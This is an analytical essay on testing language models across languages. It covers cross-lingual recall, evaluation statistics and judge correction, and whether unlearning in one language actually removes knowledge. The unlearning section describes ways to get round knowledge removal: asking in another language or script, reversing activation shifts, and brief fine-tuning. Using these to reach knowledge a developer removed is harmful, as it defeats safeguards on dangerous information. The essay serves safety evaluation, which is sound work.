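Scientists around the world publish much of their work in English. If an English source contains the same information as a foreign one, a model can learn it from the English source, and a question in English should be enough to test for it. INCLUDE-2.0 supports this for ordinary knowledge, since asking in the original language gave models almost no extra access to regional facts that English text covers well. The only exception is knowledge that has never appeared in English, and how much of it exists in dangerous fields is unknown.

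Models can also translate a question themselves and reason about it in another language. They don't always do so when it would help, but an evaluator can tell them to without translating the test, as Diskind and colleagues did.

Search may be a more complete remedy. In the WALDO study, Ki and colleagues found that commercial models could usually extract a fact from a foreign-language document when asked in English. This suggests that a model tested only in English, but with good search tools, could use much of the information available in other languages. Participants in Anthropic's expert exercises generally had access to web search.

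However, Ki and colleagues supplied the documents, so they didn't test whether a model would search for a Korean source when asked in English. They repeated the study with a retrieval system and found similar results, but the articles came from Wikipedia. Specialist documents may be harder to find and understand.

The results were very different when an English article contradicted the one in the other language. Across eight models, answers matched the other-language article an average of 55.7 percentage points more often when the question was in that language than when it was in English. To check that the study's design hadn't caused this, Ki and colleagues swapped the two versions, putting the original fact in the English article and the altered one in the other. GPT-5.5 then gave the original fact 76.5% of the time when asked in English and 20.4% of the time when asked in the other language.

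For safety tests, it matters whether English sources omit a technical detail or get it wrong. If they omit it, a model with search can probably take it from a document in another language. But if they give a wrong value and a source in another language gives the right one, a model asked in English will tend to repeat the wrong value. The model would then fail the English test, while a user asking in the other language might get the correct answer. The reverse is equally possible, so the preference for sources in the language of the question doesn't make models more dangerous in general.

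This preference isn't hard to change in models whose parameters are public. Ki and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on a small set of conflicts, which shrank its gap from 63.0 points to as little as 1.5. The training relied on knowing which article was right, and an evaluator usually wouldn't know that in advance.

Search also makes it harder to tell what the model contributes. If the model finds a public Korean document that the user could have found and translated just as easily, the uplift is small. If it chooses the right search terms, picks out the important passage and corrects the user's misunderstanding, the uplift may be large even though the document is public.

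### When developers remove knowledge in one language

A developer may try to remove dangerous knowledge from a model. Retraining without the relevant text would be the most reliable way, but it is very expensive. A cheaper method, called unlearning, trains the model further so that it stops producing certain facts but keeps its other abilities. Checking the result only in English has the same weakness as an English-only capability test.

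Xiang and colleagues trained the models that had learned about fictitious authors to prefer an answer such as "I don't know" when asked about 1% of the authors. They did this unlearning in one language at a time, then asked about those authors in all five. The table shows Qwen2.5-7B's scores, out of 100, when the unlearning was in English but the model had learned the facts in another language.

| Facts learned in | Asked in English, before | Asked in English, after | Asked in the language of learning, before | Asked in the language of learning, after |
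|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 8 | 3 | 82 | 82 |
| German | 16 | 3 | 90 | 49 |
| Russian | 12 | 2 | 95 | 85 |
| Turkish | 11 | 1 | 99 | 44 |

An evaluator who tested only in English would see scores of 3 or less and conclude that the facts were gone. But the model could still answer in Chinese as well as before, with a margin of error of about 7 points. Unlearning worked well only when it was done in the language in which the facts were learned, leaving a score of 5 or less in that language. When facts learned in German were unlearned in Chinese, the German score fell only from 90 to about 87.

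Unlearning in English affected German and Turkish much more than Russian and Chinese, which suggests that a shared script helps unlearning transfer between languages. *Multilingual Amnesia* (2026) also found that unlearning mostly stays within the language where researchers apply it, with some transfer between similar languages such as English and French. *Learn and Unlearn* (2024) had argued that unlearning can hide false information in one language while leaving it accessible in others. By September 2026, *Beyond Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026) had summarised the research as showing that forgetting across languages is often incomplete, uneven and asymmetric.

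Skow and colleagues measured how much access remains by comparing three versions of a model:

R = (p_U − p_O) / (p_FT − p_O)

Here p is the average likelihood of the right answer: p_FT for the model that has learned the facts, p_U for the same model after unlearning, and p_O for a model that never saw them. If these are 0.85, 0.25 and 0.05, then R is 0.20 / 0.80, so 25% of the access remains. To make the comparison fair, Skow and colleagues stopped each method at about the same level of forgetting in the language used for unlearning, then looked at the other languages.

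| Method | Removed in the same language | Removed in other languages, on average | Other languages with at least 90% removed | Access left in the worst language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 97.2% | 81.8% | 30.0% | 49.2% |
| GradDiff | 99.7% | 110.5% | 71.1% | 26.2% |
| RMU | 100.2% | 63.5% | 18.0% | 75.4% |

A figure above 100% means the model gives the right answer a lower probability than a model that never learned it does. Even GradDiff, which had the highest average, left about a quarter of the access intact in its worst language. Most of the languages where removal worked poorly have little text online, but Russian and Chinese were also consistently difficult.

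A model trained to forget a fact can still recall it when the question is written in a different script. Skow and colleagues trained a model to forget facts using Hindi questions in Latin letters. For one question about an author's genre, the likelihood of the right answer fell from 0.538 to below 0.001 in Latin letters. In the usual Hindi script, it fell only from 0.984 to 0.955.

There is also evidence that unlearning often hides knowledge without erasing it. Xiang and colleagues found that unlearning changed the early and middle layers of their models little and the layers that produce the answer more. Using only English questions, they measured how unlearning facts about other authors shifted the model's internal activity, then reversed that shift. This recovered about 50% of the lost knowledge in Qwen and 90% in Gemma. Both figures are upper limits, because they tuned the strength of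 the reversal on the facts they were trying to recover.

Further training requires access to a model's internals, so it matters most for models with public parameters, where it may be easier than changing the language. In *Model tampering attacks enable more rigorous evaluations of LLM capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues undid leading unlearning methods within 16 steps of further training. When users can reach a model only through a company's product, changing the language or script is one of the few methods left.

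An English check isn't always so misleading. *Knowledge Beyond Language* (2026) scores how much of the targeted knowledge survives in other languages once a model no longer produces it in a given one, with zero meaning none. For languages left out of the unlearning, the score was 0.05 when the check was in English and 0.06 to 0.20 when it was in one of seven other languages. English was therefore the best of the eight to check in, though some knowledge still survived in other languages.

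Unlearning in every language would leave fewer gaps, but Skow and colleagues found that it did more damage to the model's other knowledge and its writing in many languages. Their alternative, COVER, selects a few languages from which forgetting is likely to spread. It reduced the average access left in the remaining languages by 7.8% to 27.3% compared with choosing languages uniformly.

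## How to measure capability hidden by language

A model can score higher in one language than in another because it recalls the relevant knowledge more easily in that language, has a better command of it, refuses less often, or does better by chance. No published test appears to separate all four causes, but an evaluator could build one by combining methods from several studies. The evaluator could then use it to check, for example, whether English tests miss technical knowledge that a model can recall in Chinese.

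### Choosing items by where people published them

The test needs two sets of facts from the same field, one published only in Chinese and one that English sources also cover well. If asking in Chinese improves recall equally for both sets, the language of publication doesn't explain the improvement. Harmless facts from agricultural or materials research would suit a first test, because models seldom refuse such questions and more people can write and grade them.

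In *MSQA*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) show how to check whether a fact appears in English. Native speakers wrote 1,064 questions about local culture in 11 languages, each from a local source. The team then searched for direct English evidence for the 913 non-English questions and found it for only 43. An evaluator could move questions with English evidence to the other set. A search like this can't prove that the training data contained no English version of a fact.

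Models can do better in English even on facts like these. When Chen and colleagues translated their questions into English, the score rose from 21.1 to 25.5. The way they selected questions may have contributed to the rise. They flagged questions that three models usually answered correctly in the original language, and reviewers could then revise or replace them. This makes the original versions harder for models without doing the same to the English ones. An evaluator shouldn't drop items based on a model's results in one language.

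### Writing questions in both languages

A test translated from English may not measure local knowledge. *Gold vs. Translation* (Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) tested 29 models on translated MMLU questions and on tests written in Swedish, Danish, Norwegian, Estonian and Lithuanian. It compared how the two kinds of test ranked the models, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Agreement reached 0.89 for tests of ordinary school subjects but was only 0.51 for facts about Sweden. The questions about Sweden were also the only ones without answer options, which may explain part of the difference.

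The choice also affects scores. In *MultiLoKo*, the average model score in a language could differ by almost 15 points between locally written questions and questions translated from English.

To measure how much translation flaws lower the English score, a Chinese writer and an English writer can each write a question from the same fact, and translators can translate both. Suppose the model scores 52% on the original Chinese questions, 45% on their English translations and 49% on the questions written in English. Translation flaws then account for four points of the seven-point gap between the Chinese questions and their translations, and the other three remain to be explained.

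### Varying the query and reasoning languages

The evaluator asks each question in English and in Chinese, and has the model reason in each language for both versions. With two sets of items, this gives eight conditions. The evaluator uses the facts that English covers well to measure the proficiency effect, then subtracts it, as in *The Masked Advantage*. Varying the reasoning language shows whether the model needs a Chinese question or only has to think in Chinese. If thinking in Chinese is enough, evaluators could keep their English tests and change only the instruction that sets the reasoning language.

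Evaluators also need to control the language of the answer. *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) had a model reason in various languages, then inserted a phrase that committed it to answering in English. Because every answer is then in English, the same judge can grade them all. However, the models that learned about fictitious authors in one language often recalled more when they also answered in that language, so some runs should leave the answer in Chinese.

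Models don't always follow instructions about language. Gao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Could Thinking Multilingually Empower LLM Reasoning?*, told three models to use languages other than English, and one still used English at least 99.9% of the time. Forcing a model to use the requested language can make it less accurate. *When Models Reason in Your Language* (2025) reports that training a small model on 100 examples raised the share of responses in the requested language from 29.1% to 99.6% on a set of competition maths problems, while accuracy fell from 18.6% to 4.6%. The evaluator should therefore record which language the model used, and shouldn't conclude that a model lacks the knowledge because it fails when forced to reason in Chinese.

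A third language, such as French, is a useful control because changing language may help just by making the attempts more varied. *ExpLang* (2026) sampled 12 chains of thought per problem and grouped similar ones. Reasoning in several languages produced about two more groups than reasoning in English on one maths test, and 2.6 more on another. If French helps as much as Chinese with facts published only in Chinese, variety is the more likely explanation.

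### Recording refusals and checking the judge

Each answer should go into one of four categories: correct, wrong, "I don't know" or refused. Chen and colleagues separate wrong answers from non-answers, which makes a large difference for some models. Claude Opus 4.7 answered 39.5% of their questions correctly and gave no definite answer to 38.8%. GPT-5.5 answered 55.1% correctly and gave no definite answer to only 1.7%. But Claude was right on more of the questions it attempted, 64.5% compared with 56.1% for GPT-5.5.

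Non-answers can also look like a language gap. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 11.3 in Chinese on a metric that combines overall accuracy with accuracy on attempted questions, while the older Claude Opus 4.6 scored 43.9. The newer model is unlikely to have lost that much knowledge of Chinese culture. More plausibly, it scored lower because it left more questions unanswered.

An evaluator can compare two languages fairly by scoring only the items that the model attempted in both. This keeps the difficulty the same for both languages but gives no information about the items that the model refused.

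Differences in the judge's accuracy can create gaps too. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes a judge by its sensitivity, the share of correct answers it accepts, and its specificity, the share of wrong answers it rejects. Human graders can estimate both from a sample of answers in each language. The corrected accuracy is then

(accepted share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

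Suppose a model is right 50% of the time in both languages. In English, the judge's sensitivity and specificity are both 98%, so it accepts 50% of the answers. In Chinese, its sensitivity is 95% and its specificity is 85%, so it accepts 55%. The model appears to do 5 points better in Chinese. Correcting for the judge's errors gives (0.55 + 0.85 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.85 − 1) = 50%, the same as in English.

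*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that comparing models is more fragile than scoring one, because a correction for the judge's errors may fit one model better than another. The same applies to comparing languages, so a correction estimated only in English isn't enough.

Chen and colleagues compared their judge with human annotators on 66 or 67 answers in each of nine languages, and agreement ranged from 95.5% to 100%. With samples this small, even perfect agreement is compatible with an error rate of about 4%. Not all studies make such checks. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey of 33 papers on multilingual and low-resource settings, found that researchers tended to trust LLM judges too much and usually relied on a single one.

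Some questions can be graded without a judge. About 18% of ECLeKTic questions ask for a year, and Piratla and colleagues graded these by checking whether the year matched. Evaluators could grade many technical items the same way, by matching numbers, dates or chemical formulas.

### Why the best of many languages looks too good

An evaluator who tests many languages and reports the highest score will usually overstate what the model can do. Suppose the model's true accuracy is 50% in each of 12 languages, and the evaluator uses 200 items per language. The standard error of each score, a measure of its typical chance error, is

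√(0.5 × 0.5 / 200) = 0.035, or about 3.5 points.

If the errors are independent, the highest of 12 scores will be 1.63 standard errors too high on average. That is 5.8 points, so the evaluator would report about 56% for the "best" language, although all 12 are equally good.

The inflation is smaller if every language uses the same 200 facts. A set that happens to be hard lowers all 12 scores together, which doesn't push any one language ahead. If results in different languages have a correlation of r, the inflation is about

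5.8 × √(1 − r) points.

It falls to 4.1 points if r is 0.5, and to zero if the model gets exactly the same items right in every language.

Sharing items also makes a comparison between two languages more precise, and *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) recommends such paired comparisons in general. The standard error of the difference, as *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) gives it, is

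√(Var(d) / n),

where d is the difference between the two scores on each item and n is the number of items. With 200 shared items and a correlation of 0.5, it is 3.5 points. With a separate set of 200 items for each language, it would be 5.0.

Testing 200 facts in 12 languages provides less information than testing 2,400 separate facts. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) points out that translations of one question form a cluster, and that ignoring this gives the wrong standard error. Treating all 2,400 answers as independent would put the standard error of the overall average at 1.0 point, but it is 2.6 points if answers to translations of the same question have a correlation of 0.5.

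Gao and colleagues' results show how much luck can raise a score when one picks the best of many runs. They ran Qwen2.5-72B, an open model from 2024, 17 times on the same English questions, changing only the random seed. Four runs chosen at random included a right answer for 65.9% of questions on average, while the best four included one for 71.2%, a gain of 5.3 points from luck. Picking the best four of 17 languages instead of a random four added 4.3 points, which luck alone could explain.

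The evaluator can correct this inflation by using one set of items to choose a language and another to measure the model's accuracy in it. In the example with 12 equally good languages, the chosen language would score 50% on average on the new items. If there are only 200 items, the evaluator can choose on one half and measure on the other, then swap the halves and average the two results. Rerunning the same items corrects only for chance variation in the model's answers. The chosen language may still score higher because those particular items happened to favor it.

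The chosen language may still not be the best one. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026), which studies the same problem in model rankings, found that correcting the scores reduces the inflation but that nearly tied models remain hard to rank.

### Comparing equal numbers of attempts

Averages can hide answers that only one language brings out, so the evaluator also needs to count which items the model solves, with the same number of attempts on both sides. Suppose the model solves 60 of 100 items in English. A second English run solves 6 of the 40 that the first one missed. A Chinese run in place of that second English run solves 15 of them. In terms of the measure H,

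H = B − E − a = 75 − 60 − 6 = 9.

About 9 of the 15 added items are therefore due to language, since a second attempt would have added the other 6 anyway. An evaluator who skipped the second English run would attribute all 15 to language.

With 100 items, the estimate has a margin of error of about 6 to 9 points, depending on how many items the second English run and the Chinese run both solve. More English runs might also recover some of the estimated 9 points, so it helps to repeat the comparison with, for example, four and eight attempts on each side.

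Gao and colleagues made this kind of comparison on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, using repeated English runs, paraphrased English questions and human translations. The table shows their average results with four attempts. R1-Distill-Llama-70B is a version of Llama that reasons at length.

| Model | Measure | English, repeated | English, paraphrased | Four languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
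| Qwen2.5-72B | Any attempt right | 65.9% | 66.7% | 70.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Majority vote right | 53.6% | 52.8% | 51.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Any attempt right | 66.4% | 68.7% | 70.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Majority vote right | 49.8% | 51.6% | 48.8% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | Any attempt right | 74.3% | 71.1% | 75.5% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | Majority vote right | 62.9% | 59.9% | 60.0% |

Asking each question in four languages produced at least one correct answer on 1.2 to 4.1 percentage points more questions than asking it four times in English. With 17 attempts, the advantage grew to around 8 points. But GPQA questions have four options, and four independent random guesses include the right one 68% of the time. A model that guesses differently in each language will therefore seem to know more than it does. When Gao and colleagues took a majority vote instead, four languages did worse than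 four English runs for all three models. The test should use questions without answer options, because lucky guesses are much rarer on them.

### Cheaper ways to find the same knowledge

Writing and grading a test in another language is expensive, so it matters whether a cheaper method recovers the same items. No item-by-item comparison appears to have been published, and most of the evidence consists of totals.

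Sampling more in English is the simplest method. In the ECLeKTic test by Diskind and colleagues, going from one attempt in English to 13 produced about three-quarters of the gain from 13 attempts in languages the model chose. The remaining 9 points are the minimum share of questions that the model solved only when it chose the languages, because it may have solved some others only in the English attempts.

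Letting the model choose its reasoning language takes little effort, but the wording of the instruction matters. When Gao and colleagues left the choice open, their models chose English at least 99.7% of the time. Diskind and colleagues had more success by asking the model to think about where the fact came from. Science and maths questions rarely have an obvious language of origin, which may explain part of the difference. This also suggests that asking about a fact's origin will work less well for technical questions than for questions about an Argentine lawyer.

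If the evaluator knows the source language, they can tell the model to reason in it. On ECLeKTic questions asked in English, the model answered 52.9% correctly in a single attempt this way, 3.7 points more than when it reasoned in English. Each score has a standard error of about 2.5 points, so the gain could be due to chance.

Developers, and anyone testing a model with public parameters, can fine-tune the model, which means training it further. Chua, Ghazi and colleagues (2024) found in *Crosslingual Capabilities and Knowledge Barriers in Multilingual Large Language Models* that training models on text that mixed several languages narrowed the gap between languages, even when the text was unrelated to the test questions. Unrelated text is the right choice for an evaluation, because text about the subject could teach the model the answers. The study used older models, and a narrower average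 gap doesn't show that training recovered the same items that asking in Chinese would have.

An evaluator can compare methods by giving each the same number of attempts on the same items. Suppose a model, when asked in Chinese, solves 15 items that it missed in a first English run. If it solves 13 of those 15 when it can choose its language, letting it choose is a good substitute for asking in Chinese. If it instead solves 15 of the missed items but only 5 of them are among those solved in Chinese, the methods complement each other and the evaluator needs both.

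### What each view predicts

The three views predict different patterns in the results:

| Result | What it favours |
|---|---|
| Chinese adds more than another English run, but only for facts published in Chinese, and French doesn't | The access view |
| English scores highest on both sets of items, and more English attempts recover whatever Chinese adds | The proficiency view |
| The model is equally accurate in both languages when it answers, but refuses less in Chinese | The safeguards view |
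| French adds as much as Chinese on both sets of items | More varied attempts, whatever the language |

A real model may well show a mixture of these effects. For example, prompting in Chinese could add 9 correct answers on 100 facts published only in Chinese, and 2 on 100 facts that English sources cover well. The difference of 7 would be evidence that Chinese prompts give access to knowledge that English prompts miss, while the other 2 could come from more varied attempts. If the model also refused fewer hazardous questions in Chinese, the safeguards view would be right too, but about a separate risk.

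A value of H near zero supports the proficiency view only if the test could have detected an effect. With 100 items and a margin of error of 6 to 9 points, an access effect of 5 points could easily go unnoticed.

### Choosing languages on a small budget

An evaluator with little money should first find out which languages the relevant literature is written in. Experts can name the countries with a strong research tradition in the field, and publication databases can show how much of the work has never appeared in English. If nearly all of the work has appeared in English, the money is probably better spent on more attempts in English than on testing in other languages.

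The best remaining languages to test are those the model handles well. In *The Masked Advantage*, Zhang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.69 across 13 languages between the amount of text and data available in a language and how well models answered local questions in that language relative to English. The developer's home language should also get priority, so a Chinese model should be tested in Chinese even if the budget allows only one language besides English.

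The model can help choose the languages, but its suggestions may be too narrow. Diskind and colleagues had it predict a few promising languages for each ECLeKTic question. The combined answer was right 54.8% of the time, compared with 54.0% for a fixed set of languages. But at least one attempt was right for only 64.5% of questions, compared with 79.3% for the fixed set, partly because the model made fewer attempts.

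Testing fewer languages also reduces how much luck inflates the best score. With 200 items and independent errors, the best of three equally good languages will score about 3 points too high on average, compared with nearly 6 for the best of 12.

With 300 items, the evaluator could use 100 to choose among three candidate languages, then run the model on the other 200 twice in English and once in the chosen language. This takes 900 answers. Running 200 items once in each of 12 languages takes 2,400, and includes neither a second English run nor fresh items for testing the chosen language. If the results resembled the example with 9 added items per 100, the margin of error would be about 4 to 6 points, small enough to distinguish that effect from zero.
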